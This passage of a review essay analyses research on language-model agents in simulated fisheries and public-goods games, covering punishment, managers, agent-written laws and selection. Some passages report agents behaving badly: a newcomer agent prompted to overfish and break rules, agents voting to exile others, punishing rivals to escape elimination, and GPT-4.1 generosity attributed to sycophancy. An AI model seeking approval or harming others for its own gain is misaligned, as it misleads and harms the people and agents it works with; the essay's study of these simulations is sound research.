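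In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to establish a practice, then added a newcomer. The prompt described the newcomer as not caring whether any fish remained and willing to break rules for money. The survival rate across all three scenarios fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, but the fishery still survived in all five runs.

In one conversation, the group had just caught 80 tons, of which the newcomer took 40. The others objected politely, and the newcomer replied that it was open to a more balanced plan. In the run that Piatti and colleagues plot, the newcomer caught less in later months. After an 80-ton harvest, the lake recovers to only 40 tons. To refill it as fast as possible, the group has to catch nothing the next month and 30 tons the month after, instead of 50 each month. Catching 80 tons instead of 50 therefore reduces the group's catch over the next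 two months by 70 tons.

Nobody had taken any money from the newcomer, though, and its prompt gave it no reason to mind disapproval. The other agents could have retaliated only by overfishing too, which would have hurt them all. The newcomer may have changed its behavior because the discussion reminded it of its later income, or because chat models are trained to be agreeable. Neither explanation involves a sanction, which has to leave its target worse off.

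Mixed groups give better evidence about what talk contributes. Curvo and colleagues combined GPT-4o-mini with stronger models and recorded how long the lake lasted.

| Group | Average months survived |
|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 |

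Agents cannot talk until after the first harvest, so groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents had usually ruined the lake before discussion could help. In the other groups, GPT-4o-mini overfished at first but cut its catch after the first discussion. In one exchange, a DeepSeek agent pointed out the large catch and proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent agreed.

That message contained a mild reproach and the number that GPT-4o-mini needed. The reproach was probably unnecessary, because the model kept to the limit perfectly when a neutral sentence in its memory stated the limit. For this model at least, talk seems to work by giving it the result of a calculation it had failed to make.

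A group can exhaust the lake even when everyone cooperates, if it forecasts badly and agrees to catch too much. Suppose four agents catch 10 tons each and one catches 20 in the first month. The lake recovers to 80 tons, so the sustainable catch is now 8 tons each. If all five then agree to take 10 and do so, the stock falls to 60, then to 20, and runs out in the fourth month. The groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents failed at about that time, and 69% of their catches were above the limit, which would fit this mistake. The DeepSeek agents did better because they caught less than usual when the lake needed to recover.

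The original GovSim does not enforce any agreement, but *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version in which agents write rules that the program carries out.

### A lake where agents can punish

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a fishery with a punishment stage. They worried that models might recognise games with stated payoffs and repeat a strategy from their training text, so their prompts don't explain how effort turns into fish or how the stock regrows. An agent learns only that it needs a certain number of fish a day to survive, and it can observe other villagers' effort and earnings.

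Each round, an agent first chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch is proportional to both its effort and the remaining stock, so the same effort brings in fewer fish as the lake empties. If $R^+$ is the stock left after everyone has fished, the next round begins with

$$R_{t+1} = R^+ + rR^+\left(1-\frac{R^+}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the lake's capacity, 300 fish, and $r$ is the growth rate. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full. With the higher growth rate of 0.6, it then adds 45 fish per round, or 4.5 for each of the ten agents. With the lower rate of 0.2, it adds only 15, or 1.5 each.

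The next step is monitoring and punishment, which works differently for the two kinds of agent Gupta and colleagues used. A rule-based agent, a simple program with no language model, picks another agent at random and inspects it with some probability. If that agent caught more than the group's limit, the inspector punishes it with some probability. A language model instead receives a summary of a few other agents' behaviour and names one agent to punish, or none. No program checks whether the target broke a rule, so the model can punish an agent that fished moderately.

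An agent's accumulated earnings $P$ then change according to

$$P_{t+1} = P_t + h - c - \gamma B - \beta V$$

Here $h$ is the agent's catch and $c$ is what it eats. $B$ is 1 if the agent punished someone and $V$ is 1 if someone punished it, so the agent loses $\gamma$ for punishing and $\beta$ for being punished. An agent starves if its total falls below zero.

At the end of the round, the group updates its norm. Each language model rewrites its personal strategy in one sentence and proposes a policy for the community. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning text appears in every agent's prompt in the next round. Rule-based agents propose numbers, and the median becomes the new limit.

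The listed parameters set the price of punishing to zero, although the description of the model requires a positive price. At a price of zero, punishers give up nothing, unlike in the public-goods experiments, so nobody gains by leaving punishment to others. The penalty is severe, usually 10, which equals more than two rounds of sustainable catch on the fast-growing lake and nearly seven on the slow-growing one.

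### The comparison with human findings

Gupta and colleagues checked the simulation against three findings about people, using only the rule-based agents. In the most relevant check, they switched off punishment after round 15. Whether the penalty was 10 or 14, the agents overfished more and the stock ran down faster than in runs where punishment continued. This resembles what Fehr and Gächter saw when they removed punishment from their student groups.

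The penalty also ranged from 2 to 18, with 100 runs for each combination of penalty and growth rate. Stronger penalties generally helped the agents survive when the growth rate was between 0.25 and 0.75, although the relationship was not linear.

These programs respond to punishment without expecting it. They mostly change by copying others who earn more. The probability that agent $i$ copies agent $k$ is

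$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(\bar{P}_k-\bar{P}_i)}}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is an agent's recent earnings and $\delta$ sets how much earnings matter. If $\delta$ is 0.1, an agent copies someone with equal earnings half the time and someone 10 fish ahead about 73% of the time. Punishment makes overfishers poorer, so fewer agents copy them, and moderate fishing spreads. People in Zurich raised their contributions before anyone had been punished, which this mechanism can't reproduce. The simulation matches the decline after punishment ends, but the underlying cause may be quite different.

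The third check compared programs with altruistic and selfish starting values. Altruistic groups survived longer on the slow-growing lake, where restraint matters most, and mixed groups did best on the fast-growing one. However, the starting values differ in punishment as well as fishing, which could account for part of the result. According to the parameter list, altruistic agents punish violations at most 10% of the time and selfish ones 40% to 50% of the time, but the accompanying text describes altruists as punishing more.

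### Language models on the punishing lake

Gupta and colleagues then ran seven language models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Each agent began with either an altruistic sentence, such as one about preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as one about catching more than others. The researchers ran ten trials per condition and stopped each trial after 50 rounds.

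On the slow-growing lake, the three strongest models lasted longer when they began with altruistic sentences, while smaller models failed early whatever sentences they began with. On the fast-growing lake, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50 and lasted significantly longer than every other model. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better on this lake when they began with selfish sentences, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

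The agents found it hard to judge the stock, as their proposed policies show. At the start, a DeepSeek-R1 agent proposed that everyone fish at full effort "to ensure the lake remains at max capacity", but by round 10 the group's target was 0.6. GPT-4o also began at full effort and lowered its proposals more slowly, to 0.9 in round 10, 0.8 in round 20 and 0.6 in round 30. Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged, which these examples contradict. The early proposals mention sustainability while recommending maximum effort, so poor forecasting explains them better than selfishness does. The agents had little chance of forecasting well at first, since their prompts did not tell them how the lake regrows.

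A follow-up experiment with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B removed parts of the simulation to find out what sustained cooperation. Groups that could vote on a policy but not learn from others' success lasted 27.1 rounds on average, compared with 17.6 for groups that could learn but not vote and 16.2 for groups that could do neither. A shared policy seems to have helped, especially for agents that began with selfish sentences, which lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone.

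All of these versions kept the punishment stage. Gupta and colleagues never removed punishment alone or varied its strength for the language models, so their results can't show how it affects the models' harvests or survival. In the introduction, they claim that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation across different models, but the only direct evidence for punishment comes from the rule-based programs. The voting result doesn't isolate the effect of punishment either, because a shared policy could improve outcomes by helping agents decide how much to fish or by helping punishers decide whom to punish.

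Switching off the punishment stage would not settle the question either, because the prompt that asks for a fishing effort, like the one in Teo's experiment, doesn't mention punishment. When choosing its effort, an agent can learn of the threat only if the group's policy refers to it, as one late DeepSeek-R1 policy did when it called for penalties.

Gupta and colleagues' measure of survival is also a problem, because they count a group as collapsed as soon as one agent starves, even if the lake is full of fish. A single punishment removes 10 fish from an agent's savings, which can push a poor agent below zero and end the run. Punishment could therefore reduce overfishing and still shorten measured survival, so a comparison of runs with and without punishment would have to report the state of the lake separately from the deaths.

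## Sanctions run by managers, written by agents or found by search

In the experiments so far, researchers decided which sanctions the players could use. Agents that write their own rules can add sanctions, and what they add shows whether they see a use for enforcement. Who carries out a sanction also matters. Peer punishment lets any player pay to punish any other. When sanctions are centrally administered, a manager or the program running the game punishes players, and ordinary players neither decide on the punishment nor pay for it.

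### Rules from a vote and rules from a search

In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) had six copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, play a 40-round public-goods game. Each player receives 10 tokens a round, the pool is multiplied by 1.5, and players can spend up to 3 tokens on punishment at the 1-to-3 rate. After every tenth round, an overseer eliminates the poorest player. A contributed token returns 0.25 tokens to its contributor when there are six players and 0.5 when three are left.

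Some groups played without any rules. Others started with a blank constitution, and every ten rounds each agent could propose two amendments, which the group voted on. The paper calls this deliberation, although the researchers had switched off the step in which agents debate. A third set of groups followed a fixed constitution produced by an evolutionary search. Over 30 iterations, a language model altered candidate sets of rules, a program tested them in simulated games, and the search built on those that scored well.

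The evolved constitution's three rules require players to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they will do so, and spend one token to punish a player who gave less than 10 in the previous round. The main rule in the best-scoring deliberated constitution instead sets a minimum contribution of 1% of a player's wealth and a maximum of 10%. It also states that any shortfall is deducted automatically, but nothing in the program did this. The maximum also limited contributions, since a player with 50 tokens could give no more than 5.

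None of the 30 deliberated constitutions contained costly peer punishment, but 29 contained penalties to be applied by a central authority that didn't exist. This suggests that the agents readily wrote sanctions against members of their own groups, contrary to Niranjani and colleagues' conclusion that self-governing groups are reluctant to do so.

The two methods also started with different information. The search instructions list the punishment action and its price, and tell the evaluator to consider whether punishment is strategic. The deliberation prompt contains the current rules, a summary of results and the agent's own contributions, but no list of actions. The deliberating agents may not have had peer punishment in mind, which would also explain why they set contributions as a percentage of wealth in a game where contributions come from a fixed 10 tokens.

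Only ten of the 30 runs were public-goods games, so the evidence is weaker than the total suggests. Ten others were trading games with no punishment action, and ten took place in a grid world where agents could attack or steal. The published count also covers only the rules in the final constitutions, so it can't show whether agents proposed peer punishment and voted it down. For the search, the paper prints only one evolved constitution from the public-goods game, which shows that the search can find a punishment rule but not how reliably it does.

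### Punishment without a rule

Agents can punish without having a rule about it, and these agents apparently did. Each run's score is

$$S = 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C$$

where $P$ is the players' average wealth relative to 40 rounds of full contribution, $V$ is the share of players who survive, and $C$ is the share of tokens spent on punishment. Niranjani and colleagues report $C$ as zero in every public-goods run, but many of their scores are lower than the formula gives if $C$ is zero.

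Their runs with a multiplier of 1 provide a check, because contributions then neither create nor destroy tokens and only punishment should reduce the group's wealth. Groups without rules ended about 230 tokens short of the 1,800 they had received. Each punishment token destroys 4 tokens in total, so that loss corresponds to about 58 punishment tokens per run. The gap in the scores gives the same number. The estimates below apply this method to the other two multipliers.

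| | No rules | Deliberated rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multiplier 1.5** | | | |
| Published score | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Estimated contribution, out of 10 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Estimated punishment tokens per run | 45 | 28 | 0 |
| **Multiplier 0.75** | | | |
| Published score | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| Estimated contribution, out of 10 | 0.1 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Estimated punishment tokens per run | 72 | 16 | about 1 |

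Groups without rules punished the most and contributed the least. They punished even more when the multiplier was 0.75, which means every contribution made the group poorer, so it is very unlikely that they were trying to enforce contributions. They were more likely responding to the overseer, because a player who spends 1 token to take 3 from a rival is less likely to be the poorest.

Rules that the agents deliberated and voted on raised contributions from 1.2 to 3.5 tokens at the usual multiplier, although nobody enforced the penalties in them. The agents may have followed the text, treated the vote as binding, or expected the penalties to be applied. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same rules, with and without the penalty clauses, to agents who had not voted on them.

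Niranjani and colleagues argue that deliberated rules adapt to incentives, since the groups that deliberated outscored the groups without rules at every multiplier. But the deliberating groups' estimated contribution is 3.5 tokens whether contributing helps the group or harms it. At a multiplier of 0.75, they seem to have scored better because they punished less.

Under the evolved constitution, players gave nearly everything and hardly ever punished. The threat of punishment could explain this, but the constitution also told them outright to contribute 10 tokens. The final ten rounds, played at a multiplier of 0.75, help distinguish the two explanations. With three players left, withholding 10 tokens gains a player 7.5, and the two others can remove only 6 by following the punishment rule, so a payoff maximiser would withhold. Players in these runs withheld only about 26 tokens over the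 whole game, when they could have withheld 300 in the last ten rounds alone. They were following the instruction to contribute even when the threatened punishment was too small to make withholding unprofitable.

The search may have kept a punishment rule that has no effect. If everyone obeys the instruction to contribute, nobody is punished, so the rule doesn't lower the score. Running the evolved constitution without its punishment rule would show whether the rule matters.

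### Laws that the program enforces

The penalties agents discussed failed partly because no one could enforce them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* makes penalties enforceable in GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery. Five agents share the lake, and each needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game.

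After each harvest, the agents talk and may each propose a law written as a short Python program. The system runs the proposal on a copy of the game and returns any errors, which the proposer has two chances to fix. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and the law's immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, move savings between agents and a shared treasury, or exile members. By default, the program confiscates any catch above a limit, so breaking the limit gains nothing and no agent has to pay for enforcement.

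The experiment covers eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 groups in each condition. A group counts as intact if it lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves, even if it has exiled someone.

| | Abundance | Declining lake | Fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact groups without laws | 52.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Intact groups with laws | 75.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
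| Catch limits adopted / proposed | 160 / 459 | 117 / 307 | 81 / 246 |
| Welfare laws adopted / proposed | 57 / 243 | 31 / 171 | 62 / 227 |
| Exile laws adopted / proposed | 3 / 117 | 5 / 200 | 5 / 147 |
| Other laws adopted / proposed | 6 / 33 | 3 / 10 | 1 / 11 |

The gain of 22.5 percentage points under abundance amounts to nine more intact groups out of 40. The gain is tentative because its p-value is 0.035 before correction for the six comparisons and 0.211 after. It also varies by model. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from zero intact groups out of five to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

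The number of sanctions among the 531 adopted laws depends on the definition. Catch limits make up 67% of the laws, and they count as sanctions if the default confiscation for overfishing is included. Exile laws make up only 2%, and some of those don't punish overfishing. One adopted law removed four of the five agents based on how long they had been in the game. The study doesn't count fines separately.

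Groups without laws could also talk, so discussion alone doesn't explain the gain. Enforcement may explain it, but writing a law also makes agents work out a sustainable catch. In the original GovSim, stating that number often saved the lake. Transfers between agents could also have prevented some starvation. Groups with laws still overfished in 19.8% of rounds, compared with 20.8% without, so the laws did not make overfishing noticeably rarer, though they may have limited its size. Testing the same laws as advice only would isolate the effect of enforcement.

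The gain disappears under fatal scarcity, but this is weak evidence about whether sanctions work. The lake in that setting eventually yields 28 units per round, while five agents need 35, so no limit on catches could feed everyone, however strictly it was enforced. Four agents could live on 28 units. The groups proposed 147 exile laws in this setting and adopted five.

To see how much the vote mattered, the researchers let one agent enact laws alone. All 32 exile laws proposed in those runs took effect, but most groups still did not stay intact. The share that did was 15.0%, compared with 2.5% under majority voting, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups with a single lawmaker also passed somewhat fewer laws overall.

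Voters' objections also depended on what the ballot showed. In a separate test of one exile law, they approved it 8.3% of the time when the ballot named the agent it would remove immediately, and 54.7% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The law's summary mentioned removal in both cases. Exile laws made up 21% of all proposals in the main experiment, but very few would appear in a list of adopted laws, the kind of list Niranjani and colleagues used to look for peer punishment.

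### One manager instead of many punishers

Putting one player in charge of punishment avoids the second-order free-rider problem, because that player cannot leave the job to anyone else. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested this in groups of five with 20 tokens and a return of 0.32. Only the manager sees individual contributions. In each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker 3.

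A worker gains 13.6 tokens by withholding all 20, so five punishment tokens cancel the gain, and the manager can afford to deter two full free riders at once. Punishing can also be profitable for the manager, who gets back 6.4 tokens for the 5 it spent if the punished worker gives 20 in the next round. The weakness of central punishment is that it depends entirely on the manager, whom the workers can't punish and can vote out only in the versions with elections.

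Grok 3 cooperated in 16% of decisions without a manager and 100% with one, while Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%. Cooperation here means contributing more than zero. But the groups with a manager could also send messages, unlike the baseline groups. Messages without a manager raised the rate to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen, so most of the increase for both models may come from the messages.

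The manager added little to mean contributions for some models. The last column covers games in which agents elected their manager, who paid 3 tokens a round to hold the post.

| Model | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.95 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
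| Grok 3 | 0.4 | 19.0 | 18.9 |

Adding a manager to groups that could already talk changed the average contribution across these five models by only about half a token. GPT-4o gave 4.8 tokens more and Claude gave 3.5 fewer. Even those differences could be noise. Seyedin and colleagues report no measure of variation between trials, and when they ran the condition without messages or a manager twice, Gemini averaged 12.0 tokens in one experiment and 5.6 in the other.

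Groups that mix models provide better evidence of the manager's effect, because their agents could send messages both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, agents cooperated 99% to 100% of the time in all six mixes. Without one, the rate barely changed in the mix that excluded Qwen but fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the other five. In every unmanaged mix containing both Qwen and Grok, those two models were giving almost nothing by round 20. Each mix had only two trials without a manager. Removing the manager also removed the rewards and elections, so the loss of punishment is only one possible cause of the drop.

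If punishment was the cause, it may have worked mainly as a threat. In another experiment, a manager from one model family supervised four workers from another, and no manager punished or rewarded anyone in any of the six pairings. Qwen workers still cooperated between 91% and 95% of the time. Grok punished nobody in the two pairings it managed, although the paper describes it as a manager that enforces through punishment alone. The experiment has no matching groups without a manager, so the workers' cooperation can't be attributed to the threat either.

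Elections did little to discipline the managers. In groups of identical models, the incumbent won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections.

Seyedin and colleagues also varied how visible punishment was. Either everyone saw it, only the target did, or the target lost tokens without learning who was responsible or why. The paper reports the effect on broken promises instead of contributions, so it doesn't show whether seeing others punished deters free riding. Claude's rate of broken promises rose from 0% when punishment was public to 2.0% when it was anonymous, and Grok's rose from 0% to 4.3%. Qwen's was about 21% in both conditions. Each condition had at most 500 messages, so Claude's increase represents at most ten.

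### Punishment and selection over generations

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) applied selection to the players rather than the rules. Groups of 12 agents played a donation game over ten generations. In each round, half the agents decided how much of their resources to give to a partner, who received twice that amount. Partners never met again, but donors saw what the recipient gave last time, along with up to two earlier donations in the chain. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the group survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

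In a second version, donors could also spend some of their resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. The two versions differ only in this option, so they allow a direct comparison of the game with and without punishment. Each model had five runs in each version.

| Model | Change in final resources with punishment | Encounters with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Somewhat higher | 0.06% |
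| GPT-4o | Little change | 1.65% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Much lower | 14.29% |

Claude, the model that benefited, punished in only 0.06% of encounters, or roughly four times in the about 7,200 encounters across five runs. If punishment caused Claude's gain, it must have done so almost entirely as a threat, which is possible because the prompt warns agents that others may punish them too. Claude's agents could also use a cheaper sanction in both arms, giving less to recipients who had been stingy, and some of their written strategies did this.

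Chance could also have produced the gain. Without punishment, three of the five Claude runs developed cooperation and two did not. In the first generation, agents in those three runs gave between 50% and 54% on average, while those in the other two gave 44% and 47%. A slightly more generous start in one or two runs could therefore have raised the average in the punishment arm.

Final resources exaggerate such differences because donations compound. If every donor gives 50%, agents finish a 12-round game with an average of about 394 units. At 60%, the average is about 931. Gemini's resources could have fallen sharply even if its agents were as willing to donate as before, because each unit spent on punishment destroys 3 units in total and the group loses the growth those units could have produced.

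Both arms eliminate the poorer half after each generation, so selection alone doesn't explain the difference between them. But selection can change the effect of punishment, because a punisher gives up resources for a benefit that goes mostly to others, which makes it less likely to survive and pass on its strategy. Comparing donations in the first generation would remove the influence of selection, and comparing only that generation's first round would isolate the effect of the threat of punishment.

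## Why contributions may fail to rise under punishment

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether punishment raises language models' contributions. Teo found that contributions fell slightly at all six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and Bin Tareaf found that they fell in four of nine comparisons. But in *Bias Cascade*, punishment raised average final contributions for all eight models tested, which are newer and include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna. Contributions ended higher with punishment in 36 of 40 pairs of runs and lower in none. Language models in general can therefore respond to punishment, so a failure to respond should be explained by the particular model or experiment.

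### Six possible explanations

A model with a fixed habit of contributing would show no punishment effect even if it understood what punishment does. *Bias Cascade* illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which people and a model are equally likely to believe that cooperation is in their interest, with probability 1/4 under one rule and 3/4 under another. People cooperate only when they believe this, so the change of rule raises their cooperation from 25% to 75%. The model always cooperates, so the change has no effect on its cooperation.

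If a model already contributes everything, its contributions cannot rise under punishment. A floor effect can also hide differences between conditions. In a commons task from the same study, agents took about 68 of the 80 available units in the first round, whether or not they could see one another's catches. Final stocks did not differ between the two conditions, but little was left after the first round for restraint to preserve.

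The player may not know it can be punished, as in Teo's experiment, where the contribution prompts don't mention punishment. It may also read the rule but fail to work out that free riding is no longer profitable. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for governing agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, argues that sanctions on agents without memory can't rely on deterrence alone and must also limit the damage an agent can do. A player whose prompt history omits punishment is much like an agent without memory.

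Players may also punish the wrong players. In the game run by Liu and colleagues, about half of the punishment went to players who had given at least the average, and players who had just been punished gave no more in the next round than the others did. Adding a sentence about being willing to spend to make a point raised punishment from 6.7 to 22.3 acts per run. The share of decisions in which players contributed anything then fell by 2.7 percentage points, but their average contribution rose by 1.45 credits, so whether the additional punishment helped depends on the measure used.

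A payoff maximiser also has no reason to contribute more if it believes that nobody will punish. In *Bias Cascade*, the gap in contributions between the arms with and without punishment averaged 0.07 of the endowment in round one and about 0.37 by round four. Players may have doubted the threat until they saw it carried out. The same pattern could also arise if conditional cooperators kept matching one another under punishment while contributions fell in groups without it, as they did in the run with published figures for every round.

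Finally, receiving punishment can lower contributions. If players carry their balance from round to round, a player who always gives half will give 20 tokens from a balance of 40, but 12.5 after losing 15 tokens and dropping to 25. Giving players a fresh endowment every round removes this problem. A player may also see punishment as hostile and stop cooperating. To separate this reaction from the effect of losing tokens, experimenters could have the program take the same number of tokens at random and tell the player that the loss was due to chance.

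### An invented example in which two effects cancel

Several of these explanations can hold at once. The invented figures below show four players' contributions, out of 20 tokens, in a late round. In one version, the prompt announces punishment but nobody uses it. In the other two, players punish, and they send the same number of punishment points in each.

| Player | No punishment | Announced, not used | Used on the two highest contributors | Used on the two lowest contributors |
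|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 19 | 13 | 19 |
| B | 12 | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mean | 10 | 13 | 10.25 | 15 |

The threat alone makes every player give 3 more tokens. When punishment hits A and B, they cut their contributions by 6 and 5 tokens, which lowers the group's mean by 2.75. The punishment effect is then

$$\underbrace{(13 - 10)}_{\text{threat effect}} + \underbrace{(10.25 - 13)}_{\text{effect of its use}} = 3 - 2.75 = +0.25$$

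A study with only the usual two arms would report an effect close to zero, even though every player responded to the threat and two responded strongly to being punished. If the same punishment points go to C and D instead, and each then gives 4 more tokens, the effect is +5.

First-round contributions can reveal the cancellation even in an ordinary two-arm experiment. The two parts are harder to separate in later rounds, because players who see that nobody punishes may stop believing the threat. The 3 tokens might therefore not last through ten rounds without punishment.

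### Contributing when it helps nobody

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested how models respond to a different threat, a disaster that can hit the whole group. Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a pool that pays nothing back. If the pool ends below 120, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability $p$.

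If everyone gives 20 units, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps $40(1-p)$ on average, which is less than 20 only when $p$ is above 0.5. When $p$ is zero, a contribution costs the player money and benefits no one, so neither caution nor concern for the others is a reason to contribute.

| Mean contribution, out of 40 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-235B | Grok 4.20 |
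|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk, original prompt | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| No risk, neutral wording | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| No risk, selfish goal | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| 10% risk, selfish goal | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| 90% risk, selfish goal | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

Under the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk. All the models except Grok gave about 20 units at every positive risk level, whereas groups of people playing by the same rules reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

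In the original prompt, the group "must" reach the target, but neutral wording made little difference to contributions. No model gave less after the researchers deleted two phrases hinting at an equal split, and Qwen gave far more. At zero risk, though, an opening instruction to care only about one's own cash lowered contributions from every model that had been contributing except Grok. Huynh and colleagues tried only one version of that instruction and never gave the players a group goal, so the drop could come from stating any goal or from stating a selfish one.

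With the selfish goal, Claude and Gemini played differently when there was some risk than when there was none, but they treated a 10% risk and a 90% risk alike. At 10%, a player whose five partners each give 20 units can keep 20 for certain by also giving 20, or expect 36 by giving nothing. A very cautious player might still prefer the certain 20, so treating the two risks alike isn't necessarily a mistake. If models treated punishment in the same way, a trivial sanction would raise their contributions as much as a ruinous one.

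The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted players who always gave 0, 2 or 4. Partner type accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions for all the models except Grok, and risk accounted for at most 5%. For a payoff maximiser in the same games, risk would account for half of the variation. Punishment might therefore influence these models more by changing what the other players give than by changing the payoffs.

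Some contributions were pointless regardless of what the model believed about its partners. With partners who never contributed, Qwen gave 12.1 units per game after the target had become unreachable, compared with 0.2 for Gemini. With partners who always gave 4, Grok contributed 16.2 units after the group had already reached the target. Addition errors may explain some of these contributions, since the prompt listed every contribution but not the total.

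Qwen's results also show that judging a model by its last round can be misleading. In games among its own copies, it typically gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and then nothing, so its groups reached the target only 2% of the time. Teo and Bin Tareaf both measure the effect of punishment in the final round. By that measure, Qwen would look like a free rider, although it gave nearly its full share over the game.

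### Contributing beside players who always give

In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents played ten rounds of a public-goods game with a fixed return of 0.3. Each group contained zero, one or two "anchors", programs that always contributed everything. The other agents in a group all ran the same model, either GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. After each round, agents saw either every individual contribution or only the average.

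Without anchors or visible individual contributions, giving started at around 55% and fell by an estimated 3.1 percentage points a round. One anchor offset 2.9 points of that decline, while two raised the trend by 4.3 points, producing a slight increase each round. These estimates exclude the anchors' own contributions. Showing individual contributions without anchors offset 3.1 points. This matters for punishment experiments such as Fehr and Gächter's, where only players in the punishment arm could see who gave what.

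The response differed between models. According to the reported coefficients, Gemini's contributions rose slightly even without anchors, while GPT-4.1's contributions started higher than DeepSeek's and fell faster. Hu and colleagues also told half of the groups that the game would last exactly ten rounds and the other half that it would continue indefinitely, but they don't report a separate estimate of the effect of this difference.

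After round ten, each agent played a single round with nine strangers and no anchors. Earlier play with anchors had no significant effect, on average, on how much an agent gave in this round. Hu and colleagues conclude that the anchors had produced strategic compliance without teaching the agents a norm of cooperation.

The payoffs may also explain the lower contributions in the single round with strangers. In the repeated game, each agent's earnings became its endowment for the next round, so contributing gave the others more to put into the pool later. If the other nine agents always give half of what they have, a contributed token returns 0.3 tokens to its contributor at once, about 0.4 in the next round and about 0.75 in the round after that, for a total of about 1.45. A selfish agent could therefore profit from contributing until round eight. In the single round, it would get back only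 0.3. Because the single round removed this financial reason to contribute as well as the anchors, lower contributions there can't show whether the agents had learned a norm.

Hu and colleagues also asked agents to predict the others' average contribution. They treat a prediction below the true average as pessimism, and a contribution below the agent's own prediction as free riding. When groups had two anchors, pessimism increased by 5.0 percentage points and free riding by 4.1. But the anchors' own contributions raise the average. If the language model agents all give 50%, adding two anchors raises the average of any agent's nine partners to 61%. An agent that predicts 56% and gives 50% then counts as both pessimistic and a free rider, even though it gives as much as every other language model in the group.

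### From behaviour to motive

Constant contributions do not show that a model is concerned for others. In the game run by Huynh and colleagues, Gemini gave 20 units when there was no risk and giving helped nobody, and it gave the same amount when contributing could save the group. A researcher who had seen only the high-risk games might have concluded that Gemini was willing to sacrifice for others. Huynh and colleagues call this constant giving a default, and say that the word describes the model's behaviour, not its reasoning.

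An agent whose contributions rise and fall with punishment may still care about the group. It may be a conditional cooperator that gives more because it expects the threat of punishment to make the others give more. An agent that cares about the group's earnings also has a reason to avoid provoking punishment, since punishment destroys tokens.

An experiment could separate these motives from self-protection by telling one player that the others can punish one another but can't take any of its tokens. A purely selfish player would contribute only if that influenced what the others gave later, so it would give nothing in the last round. A conditional cooperator would still give more than in the no-punishment arm, as long as it expected the threat of punishment to make the others contribute more.

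GPT-4.1 was unusually generous when its contributions were public and its group contained two anchors. Hu and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to seek approval, and say that its return to selfish play once the scrutiny ended confirmed this. But agents from that condition were the exception. They gave more than other GPT-4.1 agents in the single round with strangers, which Hu and colleagues describe as a mask that persisted. The test can't distinguish a mask from a real change if both continued generosity and a return to selfishness count as evidence of a mask.

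### What stated reasons can show

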